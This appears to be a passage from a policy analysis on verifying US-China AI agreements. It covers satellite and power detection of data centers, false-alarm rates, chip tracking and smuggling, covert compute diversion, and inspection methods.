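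Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts, so the number above one megawatt must lie in between. An investigator would have to tell data centers apart from cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and large hospitals, which also use power day and night. In the United States alone, millions of commercial customers are large enough to include a 100-kilowatt load.

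Other sensors help less with a search. A drone can take much sharper pictures than a satellite, but it needs access to the airspace and can photograph only the outside of the building. Instruments that detect vibration from fans and compressors must be near the suspected site, so they can confirm a suspicion but not scan a country. The heavy data traffic between chips in a training run normally stays inside the data center, so internet monitoring can't detect it.

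### What a small site could do

Whether a missed site matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban AI training above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵, and two at 10²⁷. Grok 4's training, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would have exceeded the two lower limits.

The time a site needs to reach a limit is the limit, in operations, divided by the site's speed. The table below assumes that chips run at a third of the H100's full speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, because training doesn't keep every chip fully busy.

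| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 hours | 2 days | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 18 days | 6 months | 48 years |
| 100 | 6 months | 5 years | 480 years |

Satellites are well suited to enforcing the highest limit. A developer would need about 48,000 H100-equivalents to exceed 10²⁷ operations within a year, and that is well above the size at which detection becomes difficult. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the 10²⁵ limit in six months, and satellites would probably miss it. One of the four proposals would also require monitoring any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which no satellite could check.

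The lower limits may also matter more over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so an agreement meant to prevent a particular capability would have to keep lowering its limit. If the compute required fell to a third each year, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to drop below 4 × 10²³ within three years. By then, sites able to train such a model could be too small for satellites to find.

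### A thousand data centers among a million buildings

Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts measures how many data centers his program recognized, but not how many other buildings it would mistake for one. A program that labeled every building a data center would score just as well. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false alarm rate, which determines whether a search of a whole country would be useful.

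Suppose a country has a million buildings, 1,000 of which are large data centers. A program flags all 1,000 but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,000, which is 999 buildings. It has classified 99.9 percent of the buildings correctly, but only about half of the 1,999 it flagged are data centers.

Real countries have many more buildings. OpenStreetMap has outlines for over 64 million in the United States. With the same error rate, the program would produce about 64,000 false alarms, and only one in 65 of the buildings it flagged would be a data center. For half of the flagged buildings to be data centers, it could wrongly flag no more than about one building in 64,000.

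Hidden sites are also rarer than data centers in general. Suppose the country with a million buildings has declared 990 of its 1,000 data centers, so observers are looking for only the other 10. They can cross the declared ones off the list, but 999 false alarms remain, so only about 1 percent of the entries left are undeclared data centers.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If comparing the 1,999 flagged buildings with electricity records ruled out 99 percent of the false alarms without losing a real data center, observers would be left with 1,000 data centers and about 10 mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual detection and power monitoring as independent channels. That is true for a data center that looks ordinary but uses a lot of power, but less true for false alarms. A factory with large cooling equipment probably also has a high and steady demand for power,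 so it could be mistaken for a data center in both checks.

Searches for other objects give an idea of the false alarm rate that is achievable. Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained a neural network on fewer than 100 known surface-to-air missile sites in China and ran it over about 19.6 million small image tiles of the country's southeast. In tests it had an average accuracy of 98.2 percent. In the search it flagged about 9,300 tiles, or one in 2,100, far fewer than the roughly 350,000 false alarms it would have produced by wrongly flagging 1.8 percent of them. The researchers then used another program to group neighboring detections and narrow the list. Their result suggests that a false alarm rate near 0.1 percent is realistic, at least for objects with a layout as distinctive as a missile site's. Data centers are less distinctive because they look much more like warehouses.

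Solar farms and wind turbines are conspicuous too, but finding them all still takes human work. For *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), researchers mapped them worldwide from satellite images and built a separate model to filter out false detections. They call the labor of such filtering "non-trivial," even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

After finding a data center, observers would still have to determine whether it does AI work. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses a model trained on what companies disclose about their facilities. Few companies disclose AI work, and a facility without such a disclosure may still have AI chips, so the paper treats these facilities as unlabeled instead of counting them as ordinary data centers. It describes the model as a screen for facilities more likely to do AI work, not as a way to settle any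 single case. A government accused because of such a screen could fairly answer that the model had only shown AI work to be more likely.

### Easier to find than centrifuges

Centrifuge plants are harder to find than data centers of the same size because they use much less power. The main building at Kangson measures about 115 by 52 meters. Lair and Lewis estimate that its 3,936 centrifuges do about 15,700 separative work units a year. If each unit took 200 kilowatt-hours, a high estimate, the machines would draw about 360 kilowatts on average. A data center covering the same area at the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume would use 30 megawatts, more than 80 times as much. By power use alone, Kangson would be comparable to a data center with a few hundred H100-equivalents, which observers probably can't distinguish from an ordinary building in satellite images.

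In the nuclear record, outside analysts learned of the centrifuges at Yongbyon from Siegfried Hecker's visit and of Kangson from a leaked name.

Other evidence can reveal a centrifuge plant, including purchases of specialized parts, deliveries of uranium gas and a construction pit like the one at Natanz. A data center needs no uranium, but only a few companies make its most important parts, and a large one needs a conspicuous power supply.

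One missed centrifuge plant can be enough to make a nuclear agreement fail. Kangson's main hall could make about 73 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, nearly enough for three bombs by the IAEA's working figure. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents has about 1 percent of Abilene's compute, and an AI agreement could tolerate some missed sites of that size if its limit were high and the sites' compute couldn't be combined.

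### When a state hides a site

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. They conclude that if a state does try, observers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe this as the least studied part of their analysis. No experiment has measured how often concealed data centers escape notice, so the range is a judgment about what is possible, not an estimate of how many such sites exist.

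Chip accounting gives an upper bound on how many chips a state could be hiding, since it can't hide more than it could have obtained. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for, enough for ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000. Intelligence agencies may be able to reduce these numbers with informants and secret satellites, but they may be unwilling to reveal their methods to a rival.

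### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. They expect covert sites to be hard to detect, while only a few companies make the chips and their key components. They add that chips are closer than buildings to the AI work an agreement would regulate, and that developers may learn to train a model across many data centers at once, so that no single site has to be large.

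Without an agreement, Scher and Thiergart expect companies to keep doing large training runs in a few big data centers, because that is more efficient. Anyone breaking a ban would instead want to avoid attention. They suggest that groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. A site with 5,000 H100s would use about 5 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, and Clymer's sample has no data on sites of that size. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors might have to cover even fairly small data centers.

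The main obstacle to training across sites is communication. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same version of the model and combine their results after each step. Suppose the update to the model takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each step lasts 10 seconds. If two sites exchanged updates during every step, they would need a connection of at least 800 gigabits a second in each direction. If each site instead trained its own copy for 100 steps before combining the results, 8 gigabits a second would be enough. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

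Google DeepMind developed one such method, DiLoCo. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes an improved version, Streaming DiLoCo, that spreads the communication out and lets it overlap with the computing. Clark expected such methods to become more common even though they would be inconvenient for policies that try to control AI. But the researchers said the next task was to learn how the methods behave with larger models and more copies. Their results were promising but did not show that someone could already use the approach to train a leading model in secret.

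Spreading chips over more sites makes each one harder to recognize but gives observers more chances to find one. A million chips divided into groups of 5,000 would need 200 sites. If observers had a 2 percent chance of discovering each site, and the chances were independent, they would miss all 200 less than 2 percent of the time. If the chance for each was 0.2 percent, they would miss them all about two-thirds of the time. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because sites built to the same design would share weaknesses. Finding one could lead investigators to the rest, but if observers missed one, they might miss them all for the same reason.

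Chip tracking works only if few chips go missing, and some already have. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, enough to fill 66 sites of 10,000 each. The top of its range would fill 160. A tracking system that began today would have to find these chips or leave a large number untracked. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, and expect chip monitoring to be more reliable.

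### How much could a state divert?

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, estimated how much compute China could secretly divert under a deal with the United States to slow AI development. A reader's comment on the group's *Plan A* post about further research quotes the main result, which comes from a supplement on covert projects. If China began a well-run effort one year before the deal and the United States carried out the group's policies competently, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving Washington "unambiguous evidence of violation."

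The group's scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million, and a reply points out that this doesn't account for the chance that someone detects the project later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario, reports that the group expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The untraced 1.5 percent is close to the top of the group's interval.

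These shares are small compared with the present gaps in the public record. Koopmanschap and Barten's unaccounted million is about 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling is over 3 percent. The AI Futures Project assumes that two governments with access to company records would do much better than outside researchers do now. That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend on both governments cooperating competently. The standard of "unambiguous evidence" matters too, because the United States might have strong suspicions long before it had proof.

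The post also estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would take six times as long to get through an "intelligence explosion," a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research. Its 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times as long. If that is right, a small hidden project would fall far behind one using most of the world's chips, but could still catch up if the open projects stopped. The post reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

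## Could rivals agree on observed facts about AI?

The AI Futures Project's estimate of secret diversion assumes a deal between Washington and Beijing that does not exist. The two governments did begin talks about AI in September 2026, and these show which promises they might make first. Public evidence can help check a promise only after someone has made it.

### What Washington and Beijing have announced

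China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in the United States during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a few days later, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

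The United States and China do not use the same name for the subject. The White House calls their talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Donald Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using "artificial intelligence," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

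The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel. It is also unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

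Before the next meeting, 玉渊谭天, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, published a likely agenda in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that the two sides could define and grade serious risks, settle which incidents each must report and how fast, and give other countries a voice. Bessent gave a similar list in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither list includes chips, data centers or compute.

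Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control," as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, and Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or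 only the whole operation. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. No report of it seems to have appeared by 4 December.

In press accounts of these talks, neither government cites public data on the other's compute. Bessent came closest when he said, without giving figures, that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips and that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. Because Chinese buyers need American licenses for the H200, the US government presumably has better records of those orders than any outside analyst.

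### A data center at three levels

Rivals would probably agree that a large data center exists. The Federation of American Scientists illustrated its study with a picture of Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, taken by a European satellite in November 2024, and anyone can find the site on Google Earth. A government that distrusts one seller of satellite pictures can use its own satellite or buy from another seller. The federation gives prices from roughly $15 a square kilometer, so a picture of a campus the size of the one in Abilene could cost about $50, before any minimum order.

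*Function* is harder to agree on. Few people would dispute that the building is a data center, but its chips can switch from training to serving customers without any change outside, so a correct answer about its use can be out of date within days. AI has no equivalent yet of the samples that inspectors took at Natanz. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, lists as an unsolved problem how to predict the power that a given AI task should use, so that meter readings could be used to expose a false account of the task.

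A country can't breach a commitment it hasn't made, and even a campus as large as Abilene's breaks no international rule. The closest the United States and China have come to a commitment on AI is the Shenzhen understanding, which the two governments describe differently.

### What the nuclear system has

| What a finding needs | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | None that limits compute or training |
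| Declarations | Members must declare their material and facilities | Companies announce sites and file permits for their own reasons |
| Inspectors | IAEA staff, working in 190 states | None with a right to enter a rival's data center |
| A body to receive findings | The IAEA's board, and above it the UN Security Council | None |

Each of these mattered at Natanz, where Iran's safeguards agreement let the IAEA ask questions and check the answers. Without that system, the Institute for Science and International Security's picture would probably have done little more than embarrass Iran. Even a complete system does not guarantee agreement, as Syria's case shows.

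The last row is also a political dispute. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 28 September that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. If an institute published pictures of a suspicious campus, the two governments could raise it with each other, but nobody else would have the authority to judge it. That may be enough to start with, since the Cold War superpowers monitored most of their agreements themselves, without an international agency to rule on who had cheated.

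### Promises that a picture can test

The official findings against Iran and Syria were largely about what the two governments had failed to declare. A similar duty to declare sites in an AI agreement could help governments avoid much of the argument over what a data center is used for. Two governments could promise to declare every data center above 50 megawatts of IT power before anyone cleared the land. If an image later showed an undeclared one, its existence would be the breach, whatever its computers were doing.

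Under such a rule, an owner could plausibly dispute any estimate below about 70 megawatts, because outside estimates of power can be wrong by a factor of about 1.4. A duty that began only when the chips arrived would leave the same gap that let Iran build its halls at Natanz without declaring them. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

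| Promise | What public evidence can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every site above 50 megawatts | Cleared land, halls, cooling equipment | Smaller sites, and those near the limit |
| Shut down a named site | Still fans, no vapor, cool roofs | Whether it could restart next week |
| Train no model with more than 10²⁷ operations | Which sites are large enough to do it within a year | Whether any of them did |
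| Test models before releasing them | Whatever results the company publishes | Whether the tests were honest or complete |
| Warn the other side of serious incidents | Incidents that victims or reporters reveal | Incidents that nobody outside notices |
| Keep a human in major military decisions | Almost nothing | Almost everything |

Washington and Beijing have so far discussed testing, warnings and military decisions, the subjects on which satellites can do least to check promises. The two governments may have chosen these subjects because they are easier to discuss than limits on data centers. Checking an agreement on them would require other evidence, such as company records or access to the models.

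### Is size the fact that matters?

A limit on data centers makes sense only if their size is related to what AI can do. The best evidence that it is related is that companies keep paying for large ones. A company that could get the same results from better methods alone would have little reason to build gigawatt campuses. Governments act on the same belief. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers.

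Better methods weaken the link between compute and capability. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about seven times as much of the compute added since 2022 as China. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, it will fall to about a seventh in 1.8 years (3^1.8 ≈ 7.2). China could then match today's American models without adding any chips, as long as it used the same share of its compute for training as the United States and knew the same methods.

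American developers would be using the better methods too, so they would still be ahead. Size is therefore a better guide to who is ahead than to who can build something dangerous. In an interview after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that China was many years behind in chips, but he also warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If he is right on both points, the shortage of chips has not kept Chinese developers from building models that worry Washington. He was defending American export policy, though, and Reuters' report of the interview includes no evidence for either claim.

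Total compute also doesn't show how a country divides it among different uses. A country with 10 million H100-equivalents that uses a tenth of them for training has a million training chips, the same number as a country with 2 million that uses half.

If a Chinese company rented 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, it would add about 9 percent to the compute that Epoch AI attributed to China at the end of 2025, but images of the data center would not show who the customer was. If the November restrictions work, fewer foreign data centers would serve Chinese customers, which could make location a better guide to who uses the machines. But the restrictions also give customers a reason to hide their identity by renting through other companies.

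Baker and colleagues also argue that even if inspectors could prove that a model's training stayed below a fixed number of operations, someone would still have to show that the limit reduced the danger. They therefore concentrate on rules about the models themselves and their data and code. Under such rules, inspectors would still use size to decide which buildings to visit.

### Unequal views

Analysts can learn much more from public evidence about American data centers than about Chinese ones, partly because of the difference in public permits and partly because they learned to recognize data centers mainly from American examples. The Federation of American Scientists based its list of visible features on American sites run by leading developers, added some foreign ones, and warns that the patterns are guidelines rather than strict rules.

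An agreement that relied only on public evidence would therefore be easier to enforce against the United States. Suppose each country promised to stay below 20 gigawatts, and public sources accounted for 15 gigawatts in the United States and 1 in China. Chinese officials could check the American total fairly well. American officials would not know whether the true Chinese total was 2 gigawatts or 25, and they would have good reason to call the arrangement one-sided.

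Beijing could also object. Outside estimates of Chinese sites rely more on assumptions about which chips those sites hold, and a government might not want a foreign institute's guess to become the official figure.

If the American and Chinese governments exchanged lists of their sites, neither would depend on the other's permit system, and both could check the lists against satellite images. This would help only if both lists were complete, and undeclared sites would still be harder to find in China than in the United States. American satellites and agents can partly make up for this, but the government may not want to publish what they find.

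### The case for pictures first

The Federation of American Scientists makes the most direct case for satellite images, calling them "one complementary layer" for checking commitments under future AI agreements. Satellites can photograph a site without a prior agreement, and the images don't depend on a company's honesty. In the federation's two case studies, the builder's timetable at Ajman was wrong, and the number of turbines at Memphis exceeded the permits. The federation concludes that official timelines, permits and company publications are not enough by themselves.

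Satellite images are also valuable now because they form an archive. Europe's satellites, whose images are free, have photographed large construction sites every few days for years. If the United States and China exchanged lists of data centers in 2028, each could check the other's list against pictures that were taken before anyone had a reason to hide a site and that neither country could alter. Inspectors visiting in 2028 could not learn as much about 2025.

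The main reply is that both case studies involved announced projects that their owners weren't hiding. They show that images can correct a company's account of a known site, but they provide no evidence about secret sites. The federation also limited its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and a site a tenth that size could still break a strict limit on training. For now, images are better suited to checking declarations than to replacing them.

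### The case for looking inside

Baker and colleagues doubt that outside observation could be the main method of verification. They interviewed 18 experts and divided the problem into two parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared work is what it claims to be, and that the state is not using large amounts of compute for undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centers. Images taken from outside can help find hidden data centers but give almost no information about the computing done inside known ones. The paper lists satellite images and open sources among "less robust mechanisms" that could supplement the main ones. Lennart Heim, a co-author, had questioned in 2024 how well satellites could track compute.

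In place of pictures, the paper proposes six methods, which it calls layers:

- Security features built into the chips could keep a protected record of what the chips did.
- Devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors such as power meters could measure how hard the chips were working, while a separate, trusted group of computers repeated parts of the declared work.
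- Staff could report violations through protected whistleblower programs.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could use agents, intercepted messages and hacking.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the work. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the steps in its record and the inspectors checked 60 at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false step. They would then compare the total of all declared work with what the chips could have done. For example, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of full speed can do about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the declared work adds up to 1.2 × 10²⁶, the inspectors would need an explanation for the remaining 5 × 10²⁵.

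Measurement error limits this kind of accounting. If the sensors are accurate to 10 percent, about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a month could go undetected. That exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ but is less than 2 percent of a limit of 10²⁷. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at large plants. If a plant handled 8 tons of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent, inspectors could not rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's working figure for a bomb.

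Hardware-based methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress, and older chips without good security may need replacing. A government might also distrust a device or chip that its rival supplied. Methods that rely on people need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 percent. A government that picked its staff for loyalty could make both chances much lower.

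Access also creates the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe, since whatever lets a rival check a data center may help it steal a model or plan an attack. To reduce that risk, much of the paper's design is meant to let inspectors run their tests without seeing the developer's data or code. Nobody has yet shown that this would satisfy two rival militaries.

A meter in a known data center can't detect an undeclared cluster, so any scheme for looking inside data centers also needs a count of the chips or a search for hidden sites. Public evidence can contribute to both. The federation describes images as one method in a "wider toolkit," and the two sides mainly disagree about how much to rely on images before the other methods exist. The hardware still has to be built and tested, so for the next few years the practical choice is between images, staff and intelligence agencies. Of these, only images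 produce evidence that a third country can easily check for itself.

### What publication can do wrong

Some people may argue that nobody should publish maps of data centers, since an attacker could use the maps to pick targets. Data centers are large and can't move, and their cooling equipment and transformers stand in the open. The federation's study gives coordinates for the sites it pictures, including one in Dubai, to a hundredth of an arcsecond, or about 30 centimeters on the ground. During the 2026 war, Iran struck American bases in the Gulf, where companies are also building some of the largest data centers outside the United States and China.

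The published coordinates add little for a state with satellites or a friendly supplier. Iran could get pictures from China even when American companies stopped selling them, and owners often announce their sites themselves. A published map is more useful to an armed group or a saboteur without satellites, much as Google Earth was to insurgents in Iraq. Such a group could also find the federation's sources, but having the information in one place saves work.

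Publication might also speed up a race. A government may build faster if it learns that its rival's campuses are twice as large as it thought. Carnegie and Carson raise a similar worry about neighbors and the bomb. Fear of falling behind already affects AI policy. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists turned the US Congress away from regulation by arguing that strict rules would give China the lead.

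But rumor can produce the same fear, and public data can sometimes reduce it. Kristensen used public estimates of bomb material to show that China could not have 3,000 warheads. Epoch AI's figures show a large American lead in compute, which weakens the case for haste in the United States but strengthens it in China. Nobody has measured whether public data does more to raise fear or to reduce it, and the answer may differ between the two countries.

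Publishers could reduce the risk of attack by delaying their maps or blurring the coordinates, but a reader who can't find a site can't order a picture of it and has to trust the publisher. Publishers could also give exact coordinates only to Washington and Beijing. Both governments could then still check each site, but other countries could not, and neither government would face public questions if it denied what the pictures showed.
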